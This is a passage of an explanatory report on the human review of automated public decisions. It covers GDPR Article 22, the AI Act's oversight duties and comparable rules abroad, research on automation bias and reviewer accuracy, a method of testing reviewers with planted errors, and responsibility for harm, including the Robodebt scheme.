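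The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by placing an official between the software and the person affected. If a vendor scores applicants for housing and a council refuses nearly everyone with a low score, the vendor's scoring may itself count as automated decision-making. The court did not decide how Article 22 applies when one agency both calculates the score and acts on it. Its concern about gaps in protection would apply there too, but it may be simpler to ask whether the official's part in the decision was genuine. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, read SCHUFA as one of the landmark cases in which the court linked human intervention to fairness.

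Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The new text would also clarify that a contract can justify such a decision even if a person could have made it. The member states agreed their position on the wider package of data protection changes on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament will begin only once its members agree their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing article applies until the two institutions adopt a text.

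### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the system itself, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Its oversight duties apply to high-risk systems, which include software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. However, the Act's preamble says that systems tax authorities use in administrative proceedings do not count as law enforcement systems, so the duties may not apply to a model that selects returns for audit.

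The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. It can build oversight measures into the software, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

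| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean in a benefits office |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A caseworker knows that the model does badly on self-employed claimants and notices when refusals suddenly double |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output | Her training includes cases in which the model was confidently wrong |
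| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a risk score of 80 is a ranking, not an 80% chance of fraud |
| Decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it | She approves a claim that the system recommended refusing |
| Intervene or stop the system, bringing it to a halt in a safe state | Her manager switches it off and existing payments continue |

Article 14 requires the provider only to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, not to prevent it. An inspector can check that a warning appears on the screen, but it is hard to prove that a particular caseworker deferred to the machine, especially if nobody knows what the right decision was. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance testing can't easily deal with requirements like this one. While the Act was still a proposal, an opinion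 article in The Parliament Magazine recommended making randomised trials of human oversight part of the approval process for high-risk systems, but Article 14 does not require such trials.

Remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, has a stricter rule. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border forces are among the most likely users of the technology, so the exception could remove the protection where people would most want it.

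The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs, and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. If it has reason to think that the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. A public authority also may not use a system that is not in the EU's register.

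This division of duties creates a practical problem. The provider chooses many of the oversight measures without knowing how many cases each official will handle, and the office, which sets the workload, may not be able to change the screen. Corrêa and colleagues criticise the division and point out that the Act has no provisions on how long oversight should last. An office could give its reviewers authority, training and a stop button but assign so many cases that they have no time to use them.

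Corrêa and colleagues also observe that Article 14 aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and does not mention preserving human autonomy, although EU policy documents often connect the two. Overseers could meet every requirement of the article while claimants and voters still had no say in the rule the software applied.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

As of December 2026, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as benefits, employment and border control, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Commission's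 *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

The high-risk rules generally apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Union dates a system from when the first unit of its type and model reached the market. A benefits office that installed an unchanged older model in 2029 could therefore still rely on the grace period, so buyers have reason to ask when the provider first sold it.

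The Omnibus also softened a training duty that already applies. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but under the amended law they need not guarantee a particular level in any individual. The duty to assign competent overseers, which applies later, is more demanding. The Omnibus did not change Article 22 of the GDPR, so until the end of 2027 that article is the main EU rule on whether a person must take part in an official decision.

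### Britain, the United States and the Council of Europe

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by solely automated means in most cases if they tell the person affected and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data.

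The British text defines a solely automated decision more clearly than the EU's does, as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. A minister can also specify by regulation which kinds of case count as having meaningful human involvement and which do not. Such regulations could give offices certainty, but they could also allow a quick click to count as meaningful involvement.

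The US federal government has no equivalent of Article 22. Its agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memorandum treats AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety, whether or not a human reviews that output. Agencies must test high-impact systems, assess their impact, monitor their performance, train their operators, and provide suitable human oversight and accountability. People affected should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices or stop using the systems, though their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

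This covers more decisions than a rule about solely automated ones, but it is easier to undo. The memorandum is an instruction within the executive branch, so a new administration can replace it without asking Congress. The memorandum itself replaced the previous administration's 2024 guidance, under which agencies also had to let people opt out of some AI-enabled decisions in favour of a human alternative where practicable.

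California has gone further for private companies. Under its privacy agency's regulations, a business that uses automated technology for a significant decision, such as one about a job or a loan, can claim human involvement only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on firing decisions made by AI alone, but the state legislated on the subject in 2026. A ban on AI-only dismissals raises the same problem as Article 22, since an employer may argue that a manager who signed the letter made the decision. A legislature could answer that argument by defining human involvement as the privacy regulations do.

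The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that join must ensure transparency and oversight that are adequate for the context and the risks. Where an AI system significantly affects human rights, people must have effective procedural safeguards and enough information to contest decisions. The treaty neither requires a human to make the decision nor defines meaningful review. It binds only countries that have ratified it, and could not take effect until five signatories, including three Council of Europe members, had done so. A claimant would usually rely on the national law that implements it.

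### An approval in forty seconds

Suppose a public health insurer's software recommends refusing a woman's back operation. The recommendation appears on an official's screen, and 40 seconds later she approves it. The rules treat her approval quite differently:

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Does the approval count as human involvement? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Only if she had the authority and competence to change the result and considered the relevant information |
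| UK data protection law | In force | Only if her involvement was meaningful, taking account of how far the decision relied on profiling |
| EU AI Act | Duties begin in December 2027, or by August 2030 for older public systems | The duties apply either way |
| US federal memorandum | In force for federal agencies | The duties apply either way if the output is a principal basis for the decision |
| California privacy regulations | Compliance due in January 2027, for businesses only | Only if she could interpret the output, analysed it with other information and could change the result |
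| Council of Europe treaty | Depends on ratification | No set test |

The first row reflects European data protection authorities' guidance, quoted by Green, that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The UK Information Commissioner's Office says that a decision still falls under Article 22 if someone has merely "rubber-stamped" it. No rule in the table sets a minimum time.

Forty seconds may be enough. If the policy covers only people who have already tried physiotherapy, and the patient's form shows she has not, the official can check this and refuse. But if the file contains 80 pages of medical records and a letter from a surgeon explaining why physiotherapy would be dangerous, the official can't have considered them in that time. An investigator should therefore first establish what the decision required, then compare that with a record of which documents the official opened.

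The next question is how the office organised her work. An official who spent 40 seconds on each case would get through 630 in a seven-hour day. If her daily target is close to that, the office never intended her to read the files. Her authority may also be only formal, for example if she can approve a refusal with one click but needs a written justification and her manager's signature to overturn it. Emails, performance reviews and the screen design would all be evidence of this.

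Her record of disagreement is useful but easy to misread. An official who accepts 99% of recommendations may be rubber-stamping them, or the software may be right 99% of the time. It helps to check whether she caught any of the recommendations that later proved wrong. Investigators can also ask her to explain this refusal without showing her the software's explanation. A note she wrote at the time would be better evidence than her memory, provided the software did not draft it.

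The GDPR requires the insurer to show that it complied. In their guidance, the European authorities tell organisations to record how much humans are involved, and at what stage, when assessing a system's impact on data protection. Without this record, the insurer would struggle to show that the official did more than click. The patient can ask for her personal data and for information about any automated decision. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the Council's proposed changes would make it easier to refuse requests made with "an abusive intention". Once the AI Act's duties apply, the software's logs will help, but the insurer will be allowed to delete them after six months, and they may not show what the official read.

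The patient and the insurer have opposing interests in this evidence because it helps determine whether Article 22 applies. If the official's approval counts as human involvement, the article does not apply, and the patient must rely on whatever appeal ordinary law gives her. Otherwise, the insurer has made a solely automated decision and needs a law that permits it, with suitable safeguards. If the log showed that the official had opened only the software's summary and never the surgeon's letter, the refusal should count as solely automated under both EU and UK law, even though it carries the official's name.

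## Designing human review and testing whether it works

A law can require an agency to give its reviewers authority and training, as Article 26 of the AI Act will, but whether the reviewers notice mistakes depends on how the agency designs the job. Researchers have studied reviewers in online experiments, in clinics and in a child-welfare office. Some reviewers copied a machine's racial bias almost exactly, while others correctly overrode scores that a software fault had distorted.

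### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a benefits office's software recommends refusing a disability claim, and a caseworker reviews the recommendation. She needs the authority to approve the claim herself, enough time to read the medical evidence, and the skill to decide the claim without the software. She also needs evidence that the software did not select or summarise for her, such as the doctor's original letter or a phone call to the claimant.

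Finally, disagreeing with the system must not put the reviewer at risk. If the office reprimands her for a mistaken override but blames the vendor when she accepts a mistaken recommendation, agreeing is always safer for her.

These conditions depend on each other. Extra time helps little if the file contains only information the software has already used, and a caseworker with full authority can't use it well if she has never assessed a claim herself.

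### How reviewers go wrong

Automation bias can make people miss problems or act when they shouldn't, even when other evidence shows that the machine is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, call these errors of omission and commission. A caseworker makes an error of omission if she overlooks a forged payslip because the fraud software passed the claim. She makes an error of commission if she refuses a claim because the software flagged it, even though a genuine payslip in the file shows the claimant qualifies. Earlier research links automation bias to time pressure and complex tasks, and suggests people are less prone to it when they have to answer to others for their decisions.

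Professional training does not prevent it. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, cites unnamed flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55% of the time, even though they could have caught the mistake by checking information in front of them.

Some reviewers have the opposite problem, algorithm aversion. They stop using a system's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than they are. Others show selective adherence, following advice when it confirms what they already believe. A tax inspector who distrusts builders might accept every flag against a builder and look for reasons to dismiss flags against dentists, yet her overall rate of disagreement with the system could look normal.

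### Two experiments with biased advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people in the United States screen candidates for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified men, two of them white and two Asian, Black or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so they could control the level of bias.

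Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about equal rates. When the AI recommended only white candidates for a high-status job, participants favoured white candidates about 90% of the time, and they favoured non-white candidates at about the same rate when it recommended only those. When the bias was moderate, participants' choices did not differ statistically significantly from the AI's. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor shifted towards them in some conditions.

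Each choice looked reasonable on its own because the candidates were equally qualified. The bias appeared only across many decisions, so a participant could not have discovered it by reading one set of CVs more carefully. To catch this kind of bias, an employer has to compare outcomes between groups as well as check individual recommendations.

Researchers hired the participants online for a task of about 25 minutes. They were not recruitment staff, and nobody's job depended on their choices. The result is also weaker evidence for bias training than some coverage implied. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reported that bias dropped by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations. Wilson and colleagues describe the drop as a trend, and none of the individual comparisons behind it was statistically significant.

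In a European Commission Joint Research Centre study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

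About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third had a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans. The rest had a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told each person which system they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make the professionals more careful. They followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Professionals without AI tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and against Italians.

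This happened even though the professionals relied fairly little on the AI, so reviewers can evidently disagree with a machine often and still pass on its bias. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, so Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they showed more algorithm aversion than automation bias.

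The researchers also conclude that professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. Their data only partly support this. People's stated preferences did influence whom they chose, but about as strongly without AI as with either system.

In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They wanted guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends giving decision-makers clear rules on when to override the AI, and data on their own performance. A benefits office, for example, could tell a caseworker each month which of her decisions a tribunal reversed, and why.

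### How staff in Allegheny County caught mistakes

Some of the best evidence that review can work comes from Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline, where staff use a tool to help decide which reports to investigate. Since August 2016, the tool has searched public records and given most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. During the period studied, the tool labeled a case a "mandatory" investigation if it predicted a high enough risk that the child would have to leave home. Staff then needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

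The county later discovered that a fault had put wrong data into the model, often by recording a zero where a family had a history with public services, so some of the scores displayed to staff were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with staff decisions, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced.

Staff investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those mislabelled as mandatory. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Visits to the families support these choices, since social workers accepted for services more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families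 in that range.

The staff paid some attention to the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label, compared with 71% afterwards.

The researchers measured mistakes against the score the model should have shown, which could itself be a poor prediction, so the figures do not show how often staff were right about the danger to a child. Many of the errors in the scores were also small, so a case wrongly given the mandatory label might still have deserved a visit.

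De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result. Staff had heard the call, had the access and time to look up the correct information in the county's records, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Because the study examined past decisions, it cannot show which of these reasons mattered most, or whether people hired later would do as well.

### When people improve on the machine

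Other experiments help explain the difference between Allegheny and the hiring studies. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in standard deviations so they could compare tasks scored in different ways. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

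When people were better at the task than the AI, combining the two beat either alone by 0.46 on average, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision.

In one set of experiments, an AI was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews and people were 55% accurate. Together they scored 69%, so the AI would have done better alone. On identifying birds in photographs, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81%. Together they scored 90%, more than either scored alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

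These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update restricted to generative AI, covering 1,955 results from 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few of the studies had tested the AI alone. AI agents did nearly all the work of finding papers and extracting numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples, so the exact figures need independent confirmation. Still, the agreement with the 2024 review is notable because the two reviews share very few studies.

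Before it introduces review, an agency should therefore compare the decisions made by its staff alone, by the software alone, and by the two together. If it tests only whether the software improves staff decisions, it may miss that giving staff the final say leads to worse decisions than using the software alone.

The studies also suggest that people add most when they have evidence the software lacks, such as a caseworker's conversation with a claimant who explains why her payslips stop in March. Allegheny's staff could compare the score with a caller's account and with records that contradicted it. The professionals in the European experiment saw only the characteristics that the AI could use, and it predicted the results better than they did, so they had little basis for overriding it.

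Dividing the work between people and AI may also help. In the 2026 update, they did better together when they handled different parts of a task, but this finding was exploratory and may reflect other differences between the experiments. A benefits office could have software check dates and income figures while a caseworker assesses how a disability affects the claimant's daily life.

Explanations are a less dependable remedy. The 2024 review found that they made no significant difference, while the update associates them with larger gains over people working alone. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard bad advice over several rounds, even when told how the algorithm worked. Allegheny's tool gave no explanation. Seeing the model's inputs might have alerted staff to the false zeros, or persuaded them that they didn't need to check the records.

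### Do reviewers lose their skills?

A caseworker who is competent when the office installs its software may not stay competent if she stops deciding claims herself. Review could then weaken as the software improves, because staff would have less practice and fewer mistakes to learn from.

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark suspicious growths on the video. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI in the three months before their centres introduced it with those they performed without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

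The drop of six percentage points may not reflect a loss of skill. The patients in the two periods differed in sex and in how many were sedated. The researchers adjusted for some differences, but others may remain. They also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much is found. The doctors did not find significantly fewer advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors had lost skill.

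A Norwegian trial found no lasting decline in doctors' detection rate after they stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before using AI and 30.0% after they stopped. Six doctors did worse at the end, five did better and two stayed about the same.

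Both results could be correct. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. However, some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. Every doctor in the trial had already performed at least 100 colonoscopies. Neither study shows what happens to people who learn a job with AI from the first day.

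There is too little evidence to predict how quickly caseworkers would lose their skills, but an office can measure this cheaply. It can have them decide some claims without seeing the software's recommendation, and compare their accuracy from year to year. The World Economic Forum article calls for structured practice of this kind, similar to requiring pilots to fly regularly without the autopilot. If the Polish decline was real, though, practice alone may not be enough, because those doctors were still doing some examinations without AI.

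### When review adds errors

Even competent reviewers can increase the number of mistakes an office makes, because they sometimes reverse correct decisions. In a hypothetical office, software makes 100,000 decisions a year, of which 4% are wrong. Reviewers spend two minutes on each decision. They catch 30% of the wrong ones and mistakenly reverse 2% of the right ones.

The reviewers correct 1,200 of the 4,000 errors, leaving 2,800. But they also wrongly change 2% of the 96,000 correct decisions, which adds 1,920 errors. After more than 3,300 hours of review, the office has 4,720 errors, 720 more than it started with.

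A simple condition shows when review reduces the number of errors. Let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch, and *r* the share of right decisions that they reverse. For each decision, review removes *e* × *c* errors on average and adds (1 − *e*) × *r*. It therefore helps only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *r*, which means:

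*c* / *r* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

With an error rate of 4%, the right-hand side is 0.96 / 0.04, or 24, so reviewers must be more than 24 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. In the example they are only 15 times as likely. They could reach 24 by catching 48% of errors instead of 30%, or by reversing 1.25% of right decisions instead of 2%.

The condition becomes harder to meet as software improves. If only 1% of decisions were wrong, the ratio would have to exceed 99. So even if reviewers remain as good at their work as they were when the office bought its system, they could go from helping to doing harm after an upgrade.

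The office could instead spend the same hours on the decisions most likely to be wrong. Suppose it can flag a tenth of all decisions, and this tenth contains half of the errors. Reviewers now have 20 minutes for each of the 10,000 flagged cases. With more time, they catch 60% of the errors in these cases, but they also intervene more readily and reverse 5% of the correct decisions.

| | No review | 2 minutes on every case | 20 minutes on a flagged tenth |
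|---|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 0 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors among those cases | – | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Errors corrected | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Correct decisions reversed | 0 | 1,920 | 400 |
| Errors at the end | 4,000 | 4,720 | 3,200 |

Both methods correct 1,200 errors. The flagged review does better because its reviewers see only 8,000 correct decisions that they could reverse by mistake. One flagged decision in five is wrong, so reviewers need a ratio above 4 to correct more errors than they introduce, and theirs is 12.

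This depends on flagging cases that are more likely than average to be wrong. If the office chose its 10,000 cases at random, they would contain only 400 errors. Reviewers would correct 240 of these and spoil 480 correct decisions, so the total number of errors would rise to 4,240. For these reviewers to correct at least as many decisions as they spoil, at least one in 13 flagged cases must be wrong. An office might flag cases in which two records disagree, or cases from groups for which the software has done badly in the past, such as self-employed claimants.

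If reviewers check only flagged cases, they will miss the 2,000 errors in the other 90,000 decisions. The office should check a random sample of these decisions, partly to find out whether its flags still work, and give everyone a way to appeal. Unflagged decisions would be solely automated, so in Europe the office would need a law or another legal ground that permits those with significant effects.

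Counting errors also treats them all as equally serious. Suppose reviewers look only at refusals. Correcting a wrongful refusal gives a family money it was entitled to, while reversing a correct one makes the state pay someone who did not qualify. In the original example, reviewers create 1.6 false reversals for every error they correct. Leaving aside its cost, quick review would still be worthwhile if a wrongful refusal did more than 1.6 times as much harm as a wrongful payment. Many people would say it does far more. The office should publish the weight it gives each kind of error, because voters may disagree with that value judgement.

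### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An office needs to know its reviewers' catch rate before it can use this arithmetic. Ordinary records aren't enough to calculate that rate, because they include the mistakes reviewers corrected but not the ones they missed. The office can measure the rate by planting recommendations it knows are wrong. Allegheny's software fault was an accidental test of this kind.

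To run a deliberate test, the office selects old cases for which experienced staff have independently established the correct outcome. It changes the software's recommendation in some of these cases and mixes the old cases into reviewers' normal work. Reviewers should know that tests take place but not which cases are tests. The system must prevent decisions on test cases from taking effect, so that no claimant loses money because a reviewer missed a planted error.

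If reviewers catch 30 out of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 21% and 40%. That range shows that they miss most errors, but it is too wide to detect a small improvement after training. If they catch 120 out of 400, the range narrows to roughly 26–35%.

The test must also include correct recommendations, since otherwise a reviewer who overrode everything would get a perfect score. False reversals are rarer than caught errors, so measuring their rate takes more cases. If reviewers reverse 20 of 1,000 correct decisions, the true rate could be from about 1% to 3%. In the invented example, review helps if the rate is 1% but does harm if it is 3%.

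Planted errors are useful only if they resemble the mistakes the software actually makes. Wilson and colleagues used their unqualified candidate to check whether participants were paying attention, and excluded the roughly 15% of trials in which someone picked him. But participants who passed that check still followed the AI's racial bias. Similarly, a caseworker might notice that a claimant's age is recorded as 240 but miss an outdated income figure. The office should draw most of its planted errors from successful appeals and past faults.

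The office can test for bias by sending different reviewers copies of the same file in which only the name or nationality differs. If they accept a refusal more often for one version, the office has found a bias that no reviewer could have seen in a single case.

The test should measure the effects of working conditions as well as the performance of individual reviewers. Catch rates may fall late in a shift or when the daily target rises. If the office used individual results to punish staff, reviewers might override more recommendations to be safe, which would increase false reversals. Test cases also take reviewers' time away from real claimants, so a small office may prefer a short test every few months.

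### Reading the warning signs

Between tests, an office can look for trouble in its routine records. Each of these signs is a reason to investigate, but each also has an innocent explanation:

| Warning sign | What may be wrong | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers almost never override | They approve without checking | The software is rarely wrong |
| Reviews take a few seconds | Nobody reads the files | The cases turn on a single fact |
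| One reviewer overrides far more than her colleagues | She distrusts the software whatever it recommends | She gets harder cases, or is the only one checking |
| Overrides mostly benefit one group | Reviewers follow advice selectively | The software makes more mistakes about that group |
| Overrides decline month by month | Reviewers are becoming complacent or losing skills | The vendor has improved the software |
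| Many reviewed decisions fail on appeal | Reviewers miss errors | Mainly people with strong cases appeal |

An override rate means more when the office also knows the software's error rate. Suppose reviewers override 100 of 100,000 decisions (0.1%), and an independent check finds that 4,000 (4%) were wrong. Even if all 100 overrides were right, reviewers caught only 2.5% of the errors, so the software's accuracy can't explain the low override rate.

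A reassuring override rate proves much less. In the invented example, reviewers override 3,120 decisions, or about 3%, which looks sensible for software that is wrong 4% of the time. Yet more than 60% of those overrides are mistakes. Long review times can also mislead, since a file may stay open while the caseworker is at lunch.

If tests with planted errors show that review isn't working, the office can give reviewers more time and better evidence, or direct them to cases where they have knowledge the software lacks. The Parliament Magazine article argues that an agency should not use a system in its current form if human oversight cannot prevent its biases. Removing the reviewers is justified only if the software does better alone and an agency can properly leave the decision to it. If a person must make the decision anyway, as when the state removes a child from her family, the office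 should change or withdraw the software.

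## Finding who is responsible when an automated decision does harm

When the software makes a mistake and the reviewer misses it, the person harmed needs someone to explain the decision, correct it and pay for the damage. She may also want whoever was at fault to face consequences. Some philosophers doubt this is always possible, because machines that learn can cause harm that it would be unfair to blame on anyone.

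### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) is the best-known version of this argument. It starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, so they must know the relevant facts and be able to act differently. This principle fits ordinary machines well. An operator who uses a machine as its manual describes is responsible for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something the manual rules out.

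Matthias thinks learning machines break this arrangement. He imagines a lift in an office tower that keeps adjusting to the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The operator gave no command that caused this. The manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and it had to make some mistakes to learn. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be held responsible.

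The responsibility gap that Matthias describes affects fewer government systems than it may seem to. He says the programmer is responsible for every error in a conventional program, because someone can read the code, find the fault and fix it. Software that applies written rules to benefit claims therefore leaves no gap in responsibility. A model that a vendor trains once and then leaves unchanged is an intermediate case, because nobody can read how it reaches a decision but the agency can test it before using it.

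People still choose whether to use a model that keeps learning. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be to blame for selling it without proper warnings. Similarly, officials can predict that a model will wrongly refuse some claims, even if they cannot predict which ones. Matthias replies that society cannot do without learning machines, because simpler programs cannot handle tasks such as exploring planets. A benefits office would find it hard to argue that it needs a learning model if caseworkers did the job until last year.

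### When the nearest person takes the blame

In practice, the blame often falls on whoever was closest to the machine, even when that person had little control over the failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names such a person after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the system's reputation by taking the blame.

Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators misread the situation and shut off the emergency pumps, and within two weeks a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline. But the control room had no instrument that directly showed the water level, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe where the accident began. Elish accepts that the operators made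 the accident worse, but she objects to explanations that blame only them.

A caseworker who approves hundreds of recommendations a day is in a similar position, because her name is on every refusal. If the office has never measured how many errors its reviewers can catch at that pace, it has little basis for blaming her when she misses one.

### What meaningful control requires

Philosophers have tried to say what kind of control would make it fair to hold someone responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) mainly about weapons but meant their account to apply more widely. They argue that being in the loop is not enough, since a person might only press a button whenever a light comes on. They set two conditions, which Ratti adapted for science.

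The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts relevant to those reasons. An image classifier that distinguishes wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background fails this condition, because it would label a husky in the snow a wolf. A benefits system meets the condition if its decisions would change whenever a claimant's entitlement changed.

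Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and how it may affect people. She must also be able to understand that others may legitimately blame her for those effects, but she need not be present when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. Similarly, a minister who approves a system she knows is faulty shares responsibility for a refusal it issues three years later.

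Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that a system can meet both conditions and still serve a bad purpose. They also leave open whose reasons matter. If a minister wants savings but the law entitles people without an income to support, software that reliably cuts payments tracks the minister's reasons and not the reasons behind the law. In a public office, the law should normally determine which reasons count.

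### Can the law close the gap?

One reply to Matthias is that a responsibility gap is usually an institutional choice. A legislature can decide in advance that an agency must repay every wrongful debt with interest, even if no one was careless. This strict liability requires only a fairly simple causal link between the agency and the harm. Matthias deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together, which obscures the difference between deserving blame and having a duty to pay. But he notes that taxes and insurance already spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, and he wants legislators to address the gap.

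The law can always require someone to pay compensation, but it can fairly punish people only if they had enough knowledge and control, as some people involved in Australia's Robodebt scheme did. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and the opportunity to act differently, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that imposing it without these would be unfair and hard to enforce in court. Compensation may also not affect the officials who chose the system, because taxpayers provide the money.

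### Robodebt

Robodebt demanded money from people who had received welfare benefits, for allegedly under-reporting their earnings. A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes investigated it, and Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reproduces the overview from its report. By law, a person's benefit depended on what she actually earned each fortnight. Robodebt used tax records of her total earnings over a longer period, often a whole year. If the total didn't match what she had declared and she didn't explain the difference, the system spread the total evenly across every fortnight in the period.

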